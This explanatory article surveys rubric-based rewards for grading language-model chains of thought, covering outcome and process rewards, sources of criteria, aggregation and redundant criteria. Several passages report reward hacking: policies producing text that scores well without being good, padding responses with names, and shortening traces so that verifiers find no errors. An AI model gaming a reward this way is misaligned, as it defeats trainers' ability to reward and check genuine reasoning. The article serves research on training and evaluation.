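# Grading chains of thought with natural-language rubrics: how criteria are written, scored and checked, and how they fail

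## What it means to grade a chain of thought against a rubric

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. To grade that text against a rubric, a trainer gives a second model a list of criteria in plain language, asks which of them the text meets, and turns the verdicts into a reward. The reward is used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and each training update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When models are trained to reason, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, and rubrics are one way to also reward the reasoning that leads to it.

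### Training on the final answer

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and each sampled attempt at a problem a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on whether a rollout's final answer is correct. A short program can check this without anyone reading the reasoning, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one or by running the code for a programming problem against test cases.

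The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A template told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The trainers sampled 16 rollouts per question, over five million in all, and a rule-based check gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the reasoning grew steadily longer.

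Between the reward and the training update stands the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than the other rollouts for the same problem. DeepSeek's version first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the rollouts for that problem. The update makes a rollout's text more probable if its reward is above the mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if its reward is below the mean (a negative advantage). Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard problems on a common scale. Under an outcome reward, every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler.

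*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats the case where rewards are 0 or 1. A correct rollout then has the advantage √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one −√(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct rollouts in the group. The rarer result therefore gets an advantage larger in magnitude. If 4 rollouts of 16 are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct one gets about +0.26 and the wrong one about −3.87. If all 16 score alike, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under the divisor to keep the formula defined.

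### What the answer leaves open

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64. One rollout divides the numerator and denominator by 16. Another cancels the two sixes, which is invalid but also gives 1/4. A third writes 1/4 with no working. All three earn the same outcome reward and so the same advantage, and if other rollouts in the group failed, the update makes all three more likely. An outcome reward underdetermines the reasoning because many different traces can reach the same answer and earn the same reward.

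Longer traces leave more room for errors that the final answer doesn't reveal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) points out that a correct outcome is consistent with reasoning that is valid throughout or that goes wrong and then recovers. The reasoning can even contradict the answer. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model that reasoned that something "rings three times" and then answered 2. When such a mismatch happens to end in the right answer, an outcome reward reinforces it.

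In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often models reached correct answers to grade-school word problems through faulty reasoning. Human annotators checked the steps of solutions whose final answers were correct. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's correct solutions, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed so much that the ranges around these two figures overlap.

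The starting model matters as well as the reward. Uesato and colleagues applied final-answer training to two starting models and, in both cases, used a learned reward model to choose among the samples. Among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% contained a faulty step when the starting model had seen only a few worked examples in its prompt, compared with 3.7% when it had first been trained on human solutions. An outcome reward allows sound reasoning but doesn't require it, so the quality of the steps depends on how the model already reasons.

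More recent work asks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures:

- For causal importance, they cut each trace short at every token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace. A value near zero means that the trace made almost no difference.
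- For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without, to see whether it reached the same answer both times.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward on 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had climbed by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended low, a copy of the model that learned to answer directly gained about as much accuracy, so the reasoning there contributed little. The models were small and many of the tasks evidently did not need a chain of thought, so the result is weak evidence about problems that do. A little training on good traces beforehand raised both measures, consistent with what Uesato and colleagues had found about starting points.

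*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought are both correct. By that stricter count, outcome rewards still improved the policy, from early in training and with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The two sets of findings are compatible. An outcome reward favours sound reasoning on average because sound reasoning reaches right answers more often, but the reward cannot distinguish a sound rollout from an unsound one when both have the right answer.

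### From step scores to stated grounds

The earlier remedy was the process reward model, which gives each step of a solution a numerical score. Uesato and colleagues trained one on human labels for 1,560 solutions. When it chose among a model's samples on easy problems, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers, so the extra labelling improved accuracy only slightly.

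*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from OpenAI, made the case for step scores. It used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous, subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. When the highest-scoring solution to each problem was chosen from a large pool of samples, it was right on 78.2% of a set of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

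Lightman and colleagues used their scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. A score that ranks ordinary samples well may fail once a policy has learned to produce text that scores highly. *DeepSeekMath* used process scores in reinforcement learning. A reward model scores every step, and the trainer normalises the scores over the whole group of solutions sampled for a problem. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it.

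Within a year, DeepSeek had stopped using the approach for its reasoning models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and their correctness was hard to judge. A learned process reward also leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that scores well without being good, and the reward model then needs retraining. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that outcome rewards scale well but do not locate the error, while process rewards give denser feedback but cost more to collect and are easier to hack when badly specified. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step feedback can produce overlong reasoning unless a global constraint prevents it. Research on process rewards has nevertheless continued.

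A step score also gives no reasons. A score of 0.04 on the step that strikes out the two sixes indicates only that something is probably wrong there. A rubric puts the reason into words: "The solution reduces the fraction only by dividing numerator and denominator by a common factor." A person can read that sentence, dispute it and rewrite it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes the step scores of Lightman and colleagues as "holistic" process grading, meaning one overall judgement with no breakdown, and treats holistic grading as a precursor of rubrics. Rubrics also descend from the evaluation of open-ended answers. Wolfe's introductory essay, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how the prompts for judge models in that area slowly became more detailed.

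Rubrics address only some of DeepSeek's objections. A rubric for a whole trace doesn't require a definition of a step, and a trainer can edit a criterion without retraining a reward model. But some model still has to judge whether the reasoning is correct, and a policy can still learn to write text that misleads that model.

### Rubrics, criteria and verifiers

A rubric is a list of natural-language criteria for grading a text. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), another survey and not yet peer-reviewed, defines it formally as a set of pairs, each with a description and a weight that sets how much the criterion counts towards the total. In the simplest design, a text either meets a criterion or does not, though some systems allow partial credit. The verifier, also called a judge or a grader, is the model that judges the text against each criterion. The rubric reward is the number that a trainer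 computes from these verdicts. It replaces r in the advantage formula, either alone or together with an outcome reward. Wolfe notes that an outcome reward is itself a rubric reward with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", which a program can check.

Chen and colleagues require four properties of a rubric. Its criteria must be explicit, organised, independent of one another, and open to repeatable checking. Real criteria often fall short:

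- A vague criterion is one on which careful verifiers, or repeated runs of one verifier, disagree; "the reasoning is rigorous" invites it.
- Redundant criteria test the same thing in different words and so count it more than once, as "cancels only common factors" and "makes no invalid cancellation" would.
- A saturated criterion is one that every rollout meets, so that it no longer tells rollouts apart.

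Vagueness and redundancy are faults in how criteria are written, but saturation depends on the policy. A criterion that separated good rollouts from bad ones early in training can saturate as the policy improves.

### Which text gets the grade

Papers use "reasoning" for three things. A hidden reasoning trace is the text a model produces before it addresses the user, and a product may withhold it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write traces of tens of thousands of tokens, including false starts. In one sample, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and began again. A visible worked solution is a set of steps laid out for a reader. Uesato and colleagues graded short solutions of this kind, though they called them "reasoning traces", and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line so that labellers could mark it. A final response is what the user receives, such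 as medical advice, and it may contain no reasoning.

One training run can grade different parts of the output on different criteria. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It graded harmlessness on the reasoning and the summary together.

Results on one kind of text need not carry over to another. "Every step is correct" is a reasonable criterion for a worked solution, but applied to a hidden trace it penalises the policy for trying an approach, finding that it fails and dropping it, which may be how the policy reached the answer. A verifier that reliably checks ten lines of arithmetic may miss an error in a trace of 30,000 tokens. A rubric reward that improves medical advice is no evidence that the reasoning behind the advice improved, because the verifier was not given that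 reasoning.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal analysis can show what a scoring rule implies for training if the verdicts behave as assumed. It can also show the limits of rubrics, such as in a proof cited by Chen and colleagues that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some true reward function, although the proof does not establish whether anyone would want that function. To learn whether a rubric reward causes better reasoning, researchers need controlled experiments that train two copies of a policy, changing only the reward. These experiments are expensive and require a trustworthy way to judge the reasoning after training.

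An audit of a verifier holds the criteria fixed and measures how often the verdicts are right, usually by comparing them with verdicts from people or a stronger model. If the stronger model rejects a verdict of "met", the text received credit it should not have. An audit of a rubric examines whether the criteria are worth enforcing, since even a perfect verifier can apply a bad list. Neither audit can show what a policy will do after thousands of updates against a verifier or rubric with the flaws the audit uncovers. Developers' own reports are the main source on what companies do with their largest models, but they rarely include the comparison runs that would show which part of a training recipe produced the result.

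## Where the criteria come from

A request for a French summary of under 200 words includes most of the criteria for grading the response. But a mathematics problem doesn't specify what makes the reasoning sound, so the trainer has to get the criteria for grading that reasoning from somewhere else.

Experts can write criteria, but training needs more than they can write. *ClawTrack* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on practical tasks, uses 12,541 criteria for how an agent goes about its work. Human experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked out the principles behind those rubrics and wrote the remaining rubrics, and annotators revised or rejected the poor ones.

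It takes less work to show a model the problem and ask it for criteria. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria produced this way tend to emphasise clarity, coherence and relevance and neglect what is critical to the particular task. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, measured the effect on spreadsheet tasks. Rubrics that a model wrote from the task description alone passed 42.6% of wrong outputs, compared with 29.5% for rubrics based on a comparison of several attempts. These rubrics graded finished outputs, not reasoning, but the result suggests that a model writes better criteria when it is given more than the problem.

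To write criteria for grading reasoning, researchers have used a model's wrong solutions, its right solutions, the evidence behind a question, or a reference solution. All four methods need correct answers to at least some of the problems. Other researchers start from a taxonomy of flaws, contrast correct solutions with flawed ones, or let the model being trained write its own criteria.

### Errors in wrong solutions

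Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, build a rubric from a model's failures in one field:

1. They collect reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. A language model condenses each trace to the steps that influenced the answer, which removes the approaches that the trace tried and dropped.
2. The language model reads each condensed trace beside the problem and, where available, the correct solution, and lists errors that would explain the wrong answer.
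3. It writes each error up as an item with a description of under 25 words, a keyword, and details of how to recognise the error in a new trace.
4. It merges related keywords, which roughly halves their number.

An item based on the invalid simplification of 16/64 could have the keyword "fractions" and the description "cancels matching digits instead of common factors". The details could include an instruction for the verifier to look for a digit that disappears from both the numerator and denominator but is a factor of neither.

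The finished rubrics had 234 to 296 items, too many to check at once, so the verifier first tags a trace with the relevant keywords, then checks only the items under those keywords. If any item applies, the verifier labels the trace incorrect.

Weir and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For comparison, the same model also judged, without a rubric, whether a trace led to a correct answer. The bug-fixing traces came from the SWE-bench benchmark, and the mathematics traces from NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition problems. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the averages they report.

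| Field | Wrong-answer traces rejected, without and with the rubric | Right-answer traces accepted, without and with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 12% → 63% | 100% → 72% |
| Mathematics | 16% → 61% | 91% → 56% |
| Chemical engineering | 78% → 83% | 58% → 60% |

Without a rubric, the model accepted nearly every trace in the first two fields. The rubric made it much better at catching failures, but in mathematics it rejected 44% of the traces with right answers. On a combined measure that penalises accepting wrong answers more than rejecting right ones, the rubric improved results in bug fixing and chemical engineering but lowered the mathematics score from 0.791 to 0.745.

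Some of those rejections may have been justified. The labels record only whether the final answer was right, so a verifier is marked wrong when it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The test therefore measures how well the rubric predicts wrong answers rather than how well it finds bad reasoning.

The verifier also applied the items unreliably. When Weir and colleagues ran it on the same traces that had supplied the errors for the rubrics, it rejected only 66% of the wrong traces in chemical engineering and about 44% in the other two fields. When the open model Qwen3-235B both wrote and applied the rubric, the mean of the two rates fell from 0.634 to 0.536 in bug fixing but rose in the other fields.

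In the training experiment, the policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model first trained on 1,600 reference solutions. The rubric came from 200 of its own wrong traces in each field. During reinforcement learning on 1,400 problems, a rollout earned a reward of 1 if the verifier, Amazon Nova Lite, found none of the rubric's errors in it, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on 340 NuminaMath problems rose from 5.5% to 15.2% with the rubric, 10.5% with the same verifier but no rubric, and 16.1% with an outcome reward. On 80 bug-fixing problems, the policy solved 2.5% with the rubric and none without it. Each figure is a run's best validation score at any checkpoint, so it overstates the accuracy a trainer could expect.

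Responses became sharply shorter during training. The form of the rubric probably contributed, since a list of errors gives full marks to any trace in which the verifier finds none, and a trace with hardly any reasoning offers little to find. Weir and colleagues added a penalty for short responses:

penalty = max(0, (200 − length) / 200)

The penalty is 0.5 at a length of 100 and falls to zero at 200. They report that it raised the best accuracy by 4.7 points, which put it 3.8 points above the best accuracy with the outcome reward. Both numbers fit the results above if 15.2% is the score without the penalty and 19.9% is the score with it. But they describe the penalty only for the rubric reward, so the lead over the outcome reward may come more from the penalty than from the rubric.

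### Steps that successful solutions share

Correct solutions can supply criteria too. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with problems that pair a question with a picture, such as a geometry diagram. They sampled eight solutions to each problem from a partly trained version of the policy and kept those with the right answer. If more than three remained, a larger model compared them and turned their common steps into an ordered list of checkpoints. Rubrics averaged 3.5 checkpoints of about 23 words each. The rubric reward was the fraction of checkpoints that the verifier found in the written reasoning, and it was combined with the outcome reward in a weighted average with fixed weights.

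One of their examples is about a folding door made of rhombuses with sides of 0.4 and an angle of 60°. The door is 8.0 wide when extended, and the question is how many rhombuses it has. One solution states that each rhombus is as wide as its side is long, and divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20. Another does the same division but halves the result to 10, adds 1, and then gives 20 as the answer without explanation. A grader could tell them apart with a checkpoint such as "the width of each rhombus equals its side length, 0.4".

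Jia and colleagues treat a step's recurrence across solutions as a sign that the step is necessary, for the same reason that people trust a majority vote among independent attempts. Solutions contain different detours and mistakes, so a given detour is likely to appear in only one or two of them, while a step that the answer depends on should appear in nearly all.

But the attempts all come from one model and share its tendencies. They can contain the same mistake, so Jia and colleagues tell the larger model to exclude any calculation that "appears in multiple processes but is incorrect", which works only if the larger model detects the mistake. The attempts can also share a step that doesn't advance the solution, such as restating the given lengths, and that step then becomes a saturated criterion. If five of six solutions place the figure on coordinate axes, setting up axes may become a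 checkpoint, and a valid proof without coordinates will lose credit. Because the method ignores failed attempts, it also cannot show whether a step is just as common in those.

A third of the 38,870 training problems had no rubric because the model seldom solved them and didn't produce the required more than three correct solutions. Guidance on the reasoning might have helped most on these problems. Two graduate students rated 100 of the rubrics for relevance and correctness and gave them an average of 4.18 out of 5. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the checkpoints were necessary.

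The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered an average of 55.3% of questions correctly across five benchmarks after training with rubrics, compared with 53.8% after training on outcomes alone. The difference was larger when a correct answer counted only if it matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it, at 53.2% compared with 47.1%. Training with rubrics therefore helped mostly by making the reasoning and the answer contradict each other less often.

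That measure doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid. To assess validity, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o score the quality of 100 solutions at several points in training, and the rubric-trained policy scored higher throughout. This evidence is weaker because it depends on one model's overall judgement. Checking the rubrics made each training step about 40% slower.

### Evidence along a known path

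A trainer who constructs a question already knows the path to its answer and can take criteria from that path. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LongTraceRL* for questions that a model must answer from about 128,000 tokens of documents. They followed eight links from one Wikipedia article to the next and had a language model write a question that could only be answered by working through the whole chain. The names of the people, places and events along the chain became the criteria, and a response meets a criterion if it contains that name.

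One question starts with a mixed North African population, leads to the surrender of the last Muslim state in Spain, and asks which river the surrender took place beside. The question describes each step without naming it. The criteria include "Banu Hilal", "Marinid dynasty" and "Granada War", and the answer is the Genil.

The reward for a response with the right answer is

r = 0.7 + 0.3 × c

where c is the fraction of names that the response mentions, divided by the highest fraction in its group. A response with a wrong answer gets zero, however many names it mentions.

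This restriction matters because the policy can easily mention extra names, all of which are in the documents. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong. If mentions still counted, the rollout with the longest list of relevant names would have a positive advantage, and the update would train the policy to make lists. With the restriction, all eight get zero, so listing names is not rewarded.

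Lin and colleagues trained one policy with the restriction and one without it. The restricted policy averaged 59.0 on five benchmarks, and the unrestricted one averaged 57.1. During training, the unrestricted policy earned more total reward even though it mentioned fewer of the names and got fewer answers right, because its wrong answers also earned credit.

A policy can still pad a response that has the right answer. Responses grew during training until, around step 120, many hit the limit of 32,000 tokens before giving an answer and so received no reward. The policy then went back to shorter responses, so the length limit helped prevent padding. Raising the weight on mentions from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 57.1, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy was drifting towards mentioning names for their own sake.

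The experiments tested the method on three policies, with 2,815 training questions. The middle column shows the results of training on the same questions with only the outcome reward.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward only | With credit for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

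The gain is large only for the policy that Lin and colleagues used for all their tuning experiments. For the other two, it is about one point. The choice of irrelevant documents also mattered. Lin and colleagues used documents that a search agent had opened or found while working on the same question. With randomly chosen documents instead, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached only 55.7, even with credit for names. All these scores are based on final answers, so they show that the reward helped the policy answer questions, but not whether each name played a part in the reasoning.

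### A reference chain

The policy in *Genesis* (2026) also answers questions about pictures, but the verifier compares its reasoning with a full reference chain. The researchers edited photographs so that the answer to a question changed, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short chain of reasoning for each new picture. The prompt included the correct answer and the sentence "Your reasoning must lead to the supplied final answer." The reference chain is therefore written to fit a known answer and may not show how anyone would find that answer.

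The rubric has three criteria, each scored from 0 to 1:

- *Logical validity*: whether every step is a "valid logical consequence of prior steps and visual evidence".
- *Completeness*: how well the response covers the steps of the reference chain.
- *Process consistency*: whether neighbouring steps avoid contradictions and circular reasoning.

To score completeness, the researchers pair reference steps with similar steps in the response, keeping both in order and choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. The score is the average similarity over all the reference steps, counting any unpaired step as zero. If a response matches three of four reference steps with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it scores 2.4/4 = 0.6. A response that takes two steps in the opposite order can get credit for only one of them, even if the order makes no difference to the argument.

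Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, verified validity and consistency. It can check whether a step follows from the trace's description of the picture, but not whether that description is true. A trace with the wrong object count can therefore score well on both criteria if its later steps follow from that count.

The final reward gives most weight to the answer, less to the rubric and least to the format. *Genesis* compares the rubric reward with an outcome reward on Qwen3-VL-32B, using the same data and optimiser for both. The rubric reward beat the outcome reward by 2.2 points on LogicVista, a test of visual logic; by 1.5 on simplified questions from the very hard ZeroBench; and by 1.3 on EMMA, a test of reasoning with pictures. On the four other benchmarks, the difference was 0.2 points or less.

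Little of the improvement over the starting model came from the rubric. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.5% with the rubric and to 66.4% with the outcome reward alone. The researchers did not measure the quality of the reasoning after training, so the evidence for the rubric is limited to small gains in final-answer accuracy.

### Specific or general criteria

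A criterion written for one problem gives the verifier part of the solution. The verifier in Jia and colleagues' experiment never saw the diagrams, but it didn't need them when it had checkpoints to compare with the written reasoning. When they removed the checkpoints and had the verifier score the reasoning as a whole, accuracy on the stricter measure fell from 53.2% to 49.4%, and ordinary accuracy fell slightly below that achieved with the outcome reward. Problem-specific checkpoints thus accounted for more than half of the improvement on the stricter measure. But the experiment replaced the checkpoints with a single overall score, so it doesn't show how well a good list of general criteria would have worked.

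A trainer can apply general criteria even to problems with no known answer. For this reason *ARISE* (2026), which trains agents, has a model state each criterion as an underlying kind of failure and leave out details of a single task, such as file names and exact cells. The error lists of Weir and colleagues fall between general and task-specific criteria, since each list covers a whole field. Their approach did not help for a mixture of philosophy and psychology, where the mean of the two rates was 0.567 with the rubric and 0.571 without. They suggest that the two subjects have different typical errors and that correctness is hard to establish in both.

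A general criterion may also suit some stages of the work but not others. *ClawTrack* objects to applying the same criteria at every step because an agent that is still exploring would lose marks for not yet verifying its results. The same problem arises when a verifier applies the criterion "every step is correct" to a hidden trace.

One way to get specific criteria without a known answer is to train a model to write them from the question, as *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) does, but this requires a source of training examples.

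### Rewards or penalties

Criteria that penalise errors tend to shorten the reasoning, while criteria that reward required steps tend to lengthen it. Weir and colleagues graded with lists of errors, and responses shrank until the researchers had to add a penalty for brevity. Responses grew when Jia and colleagues rewarded checkpoints and when Lin and colleagues rewarded names. Longer reasoning may be better, but a policy that is rewarded for each required item and not penalised for anything else has an incentive to include more of everything.

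An error list covers only failures that somebody has already seen. With a list of required steps, a trace can include every step and still contain a false claim. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* combines the two kinds of criteria by labelling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

Mixing positive and negative criteria can make a rubric redundant, because "states the domain of the function" and "fails to state the domain of the function" are one criterion in two forms. *SERPO* (2026), which grades answers to research questions, therefore has its model use only positive criteria for missing content. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents, has its model drop a new criterion if one observable mistake would make both it and an existing criterion fail, since the two then measure the same thing.

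### Valid solutions that differ from the reference

An error list is the least restrictive of the four sources, since any line of reasoning passes if it avoids the listed errors. The names in Lin and colleagues' questions are more restrictive, because a policy that can already connect the Marinid dynasty to Granada could skip earlier links and still reason soundly, but it would score lower.

Jia and colleagues tell their verifier to accept equivalent formulas. In one example, it correctly matched a solution that called a length *x* to a rubric that used *a* and *b*. The rubric therefore allows different notation but not a different method. *Genesis* is the strictest, because it rewards the steps of one chain in one order. It reports that the policy did worse on mathematics-heavy benchmarks if it first learned to imitate the reference chains, and suggests this was because the policy was less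 free to discover other valid derivations. The completeness score in *Genesis* also pushes the policy toward the reference chains, though less strongly than imitation does.

Hasanbeig and colleagues test draft criteria on a collection of attempts and revise any that penalise a valid alternative. Their final rubrics rejected none of the outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Revising against a single attempt did not change the grading. When the attempts came from three model families, an audit judged most of the resulting revisions to be improvements, many of them on tasks where the reference solution was wrong. This supports the worry about basing checkpoints on how one model tends to solve a task.

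The remedy is harder to apply to reasoning. A checker can confirm that a spreadsheet is correct without knowing how it was made. But if a trainer loosened the criteria for reasoning until every solution with a right answer passed, the solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would pass too.

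## How scores are computed, and how bad criteria distort them

The advantage formula takes one reward per rollout, so a trainer has to combine a rubric's verdicts into a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of doing this on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The verifier graded whole responses, so the results don't cover hidden traces, although some criteria concerned the working, such as whether a physics answer gives the energy at each stage.

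In explicit aggregation, the verifier judges each criterion separately, and the trainer computes a weighted sum:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

In the July 2025 version of the paper, Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls 0.8. If a rubric has two Essential criteria, one Important and one Optional, a response that meets only the two Essential ones scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. In implicit aggregation, the verifier uses the whole rubric to give the response one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1.

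Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The medical column shows the overall score, multiplied by 100, on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The science column shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Reward during training | Medicine | Science |
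|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating with rubric, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Overall rating with rubric, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation did better in all four comparisons, by about 2 and 5 points in medicine and 5 and 6 points in science. The science results are uncertain, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points that measure variation across repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a verifier can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can.

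The wording of the pitfalls may also have hurt the weighted sum. The formula adds 0.8 when a response meets a pitfall criterion, which makes sense for a criterion like "avoids misinformation". But the prompt for writing rubrics called for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a response meets many of those by making the mistake. The formula still adds 0.8 in those cases, although a verifier that reads the whole rubric can work out what the writer meant.

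The weights made little difference under implicit aggregation. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the policy scored 37.2 with the full rubrics, 37.6 without weights and 38.4 without pitfalls. It scored 35.6 with only the Essential criteria and 29.0 with a generic rubric for every prompt. Experts find weights hard to set. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared expert weights with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was and found an average rank correlation of 0.195. In 10 of 48 rubrics the correlation was negative, so the weights tended to favour the less necessary criteria.

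### A worked example

Explicit aggregation is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the problem of simplifying 16/64 again, with four criteria of equal weight:

- A: "states a final fraction"
- B: "cancels only common factors"
- C: "makes no invalid cancellation"
- D: "checks the result by multiplying back"

Rollouts 1 and 2 divide the numerator and denominator by 16. Rollouts 3 and 4 cancel the sixes. Rollouts 1 and 3 then multiply 1/4 by 64 to confirm that they get 16. All four reach the right answer. Criterion A is saturated, and criterion C paraphrases criterion B.

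| Rollout | A | B | C | D | Score, B and D only | Advantage | Score, all four | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

With B and D alone, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so rollout 1 has an advantage of 0.5/0.354 = 1.41. Rollouts 2 and 3 both have an advantage of zero, so they don't contribute to the update. With all four criteria, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.280. Rollout 2 now has a positive advantage and rollout 3 a negative one, although neither rollout has changed and the extra criteria add no new requirements.

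### Redundant criteria

Criterion C has the same effect as doubling the weight of B. The result looks like an improvement here only because B happens to cover the worse fault, since cancelling the sixes is worse than skipping a check. If the rubric had repeated D ("verifies the answer by multiplication") instead, rollout 3 would have had an advantage of +0.45 and rollout 2 an advantage of −0.45, and the update would have favoured the invalid cancellation. A trainer who thinks B matters twice as much as D can give it twice the weight.

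Redundancy can also turn the update against a different criterion. Suppose rollout 1 skips the check, so only rollout 3 meets D. With B and D alone, the first three rollouts all score 0.5 and have advantages of +0.58. Adding C lowers rollout 3's advantage to −0.30, so the update makes the only rollout that checked its result less probable. *CriPO* (2026) calls this suppression of a criterion, which happens when the advantages of all the rollouts that meet it sum to less than zero. Any sum of several criteria can cause suppression, but double counting makes it more likely for the criteria that the rubric states only once.

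*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which several minor criteria together outweigh an essential one. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If every criterion has equal weight, the wrong response scores higher. Overlapping criteria cause the same problem.

One remedy is to fix the weight of each category of criteria in advance, as *MBABench-2.0* (2026) does when grading financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria. Extra criteria within a category then split its weight without adding to it. If B and C share one category and D has another of equal weight, the scores in the worked example return to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method works only if someone notices that B and C belong in the same category.

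A paraphrase can help, however, if the verifier makes mistakes. The informal review *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* recounts a result by Shen and colleagues, who bound the chance that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses. The bound falls as this ratio rises:

(weighted sum of the signals)² / variance of the weighted sum of the errors

Here a criterion's signal is how strongly its verdicts separate better responses from worse ones. Suppose B, C and D each have a signal of 1 and an error variance of 1. With B and D alone, and independent errors, the ratio of squared total signal to total error variance is 2²/2 = 2. Adding C raises it to 3²/3 = 3 if the verifier's errors on B and C are independent, because C then works as a second reading of B. If the verifier always makes the same error on both, the variance is 5 and the ratio falls to 9/5 = 1.8. Adding C lowers the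 ratio when the correlation between the errors on B and C is above 0.75. Paraphrases probably share many errors, since misreading a solution would affect both verdicts.

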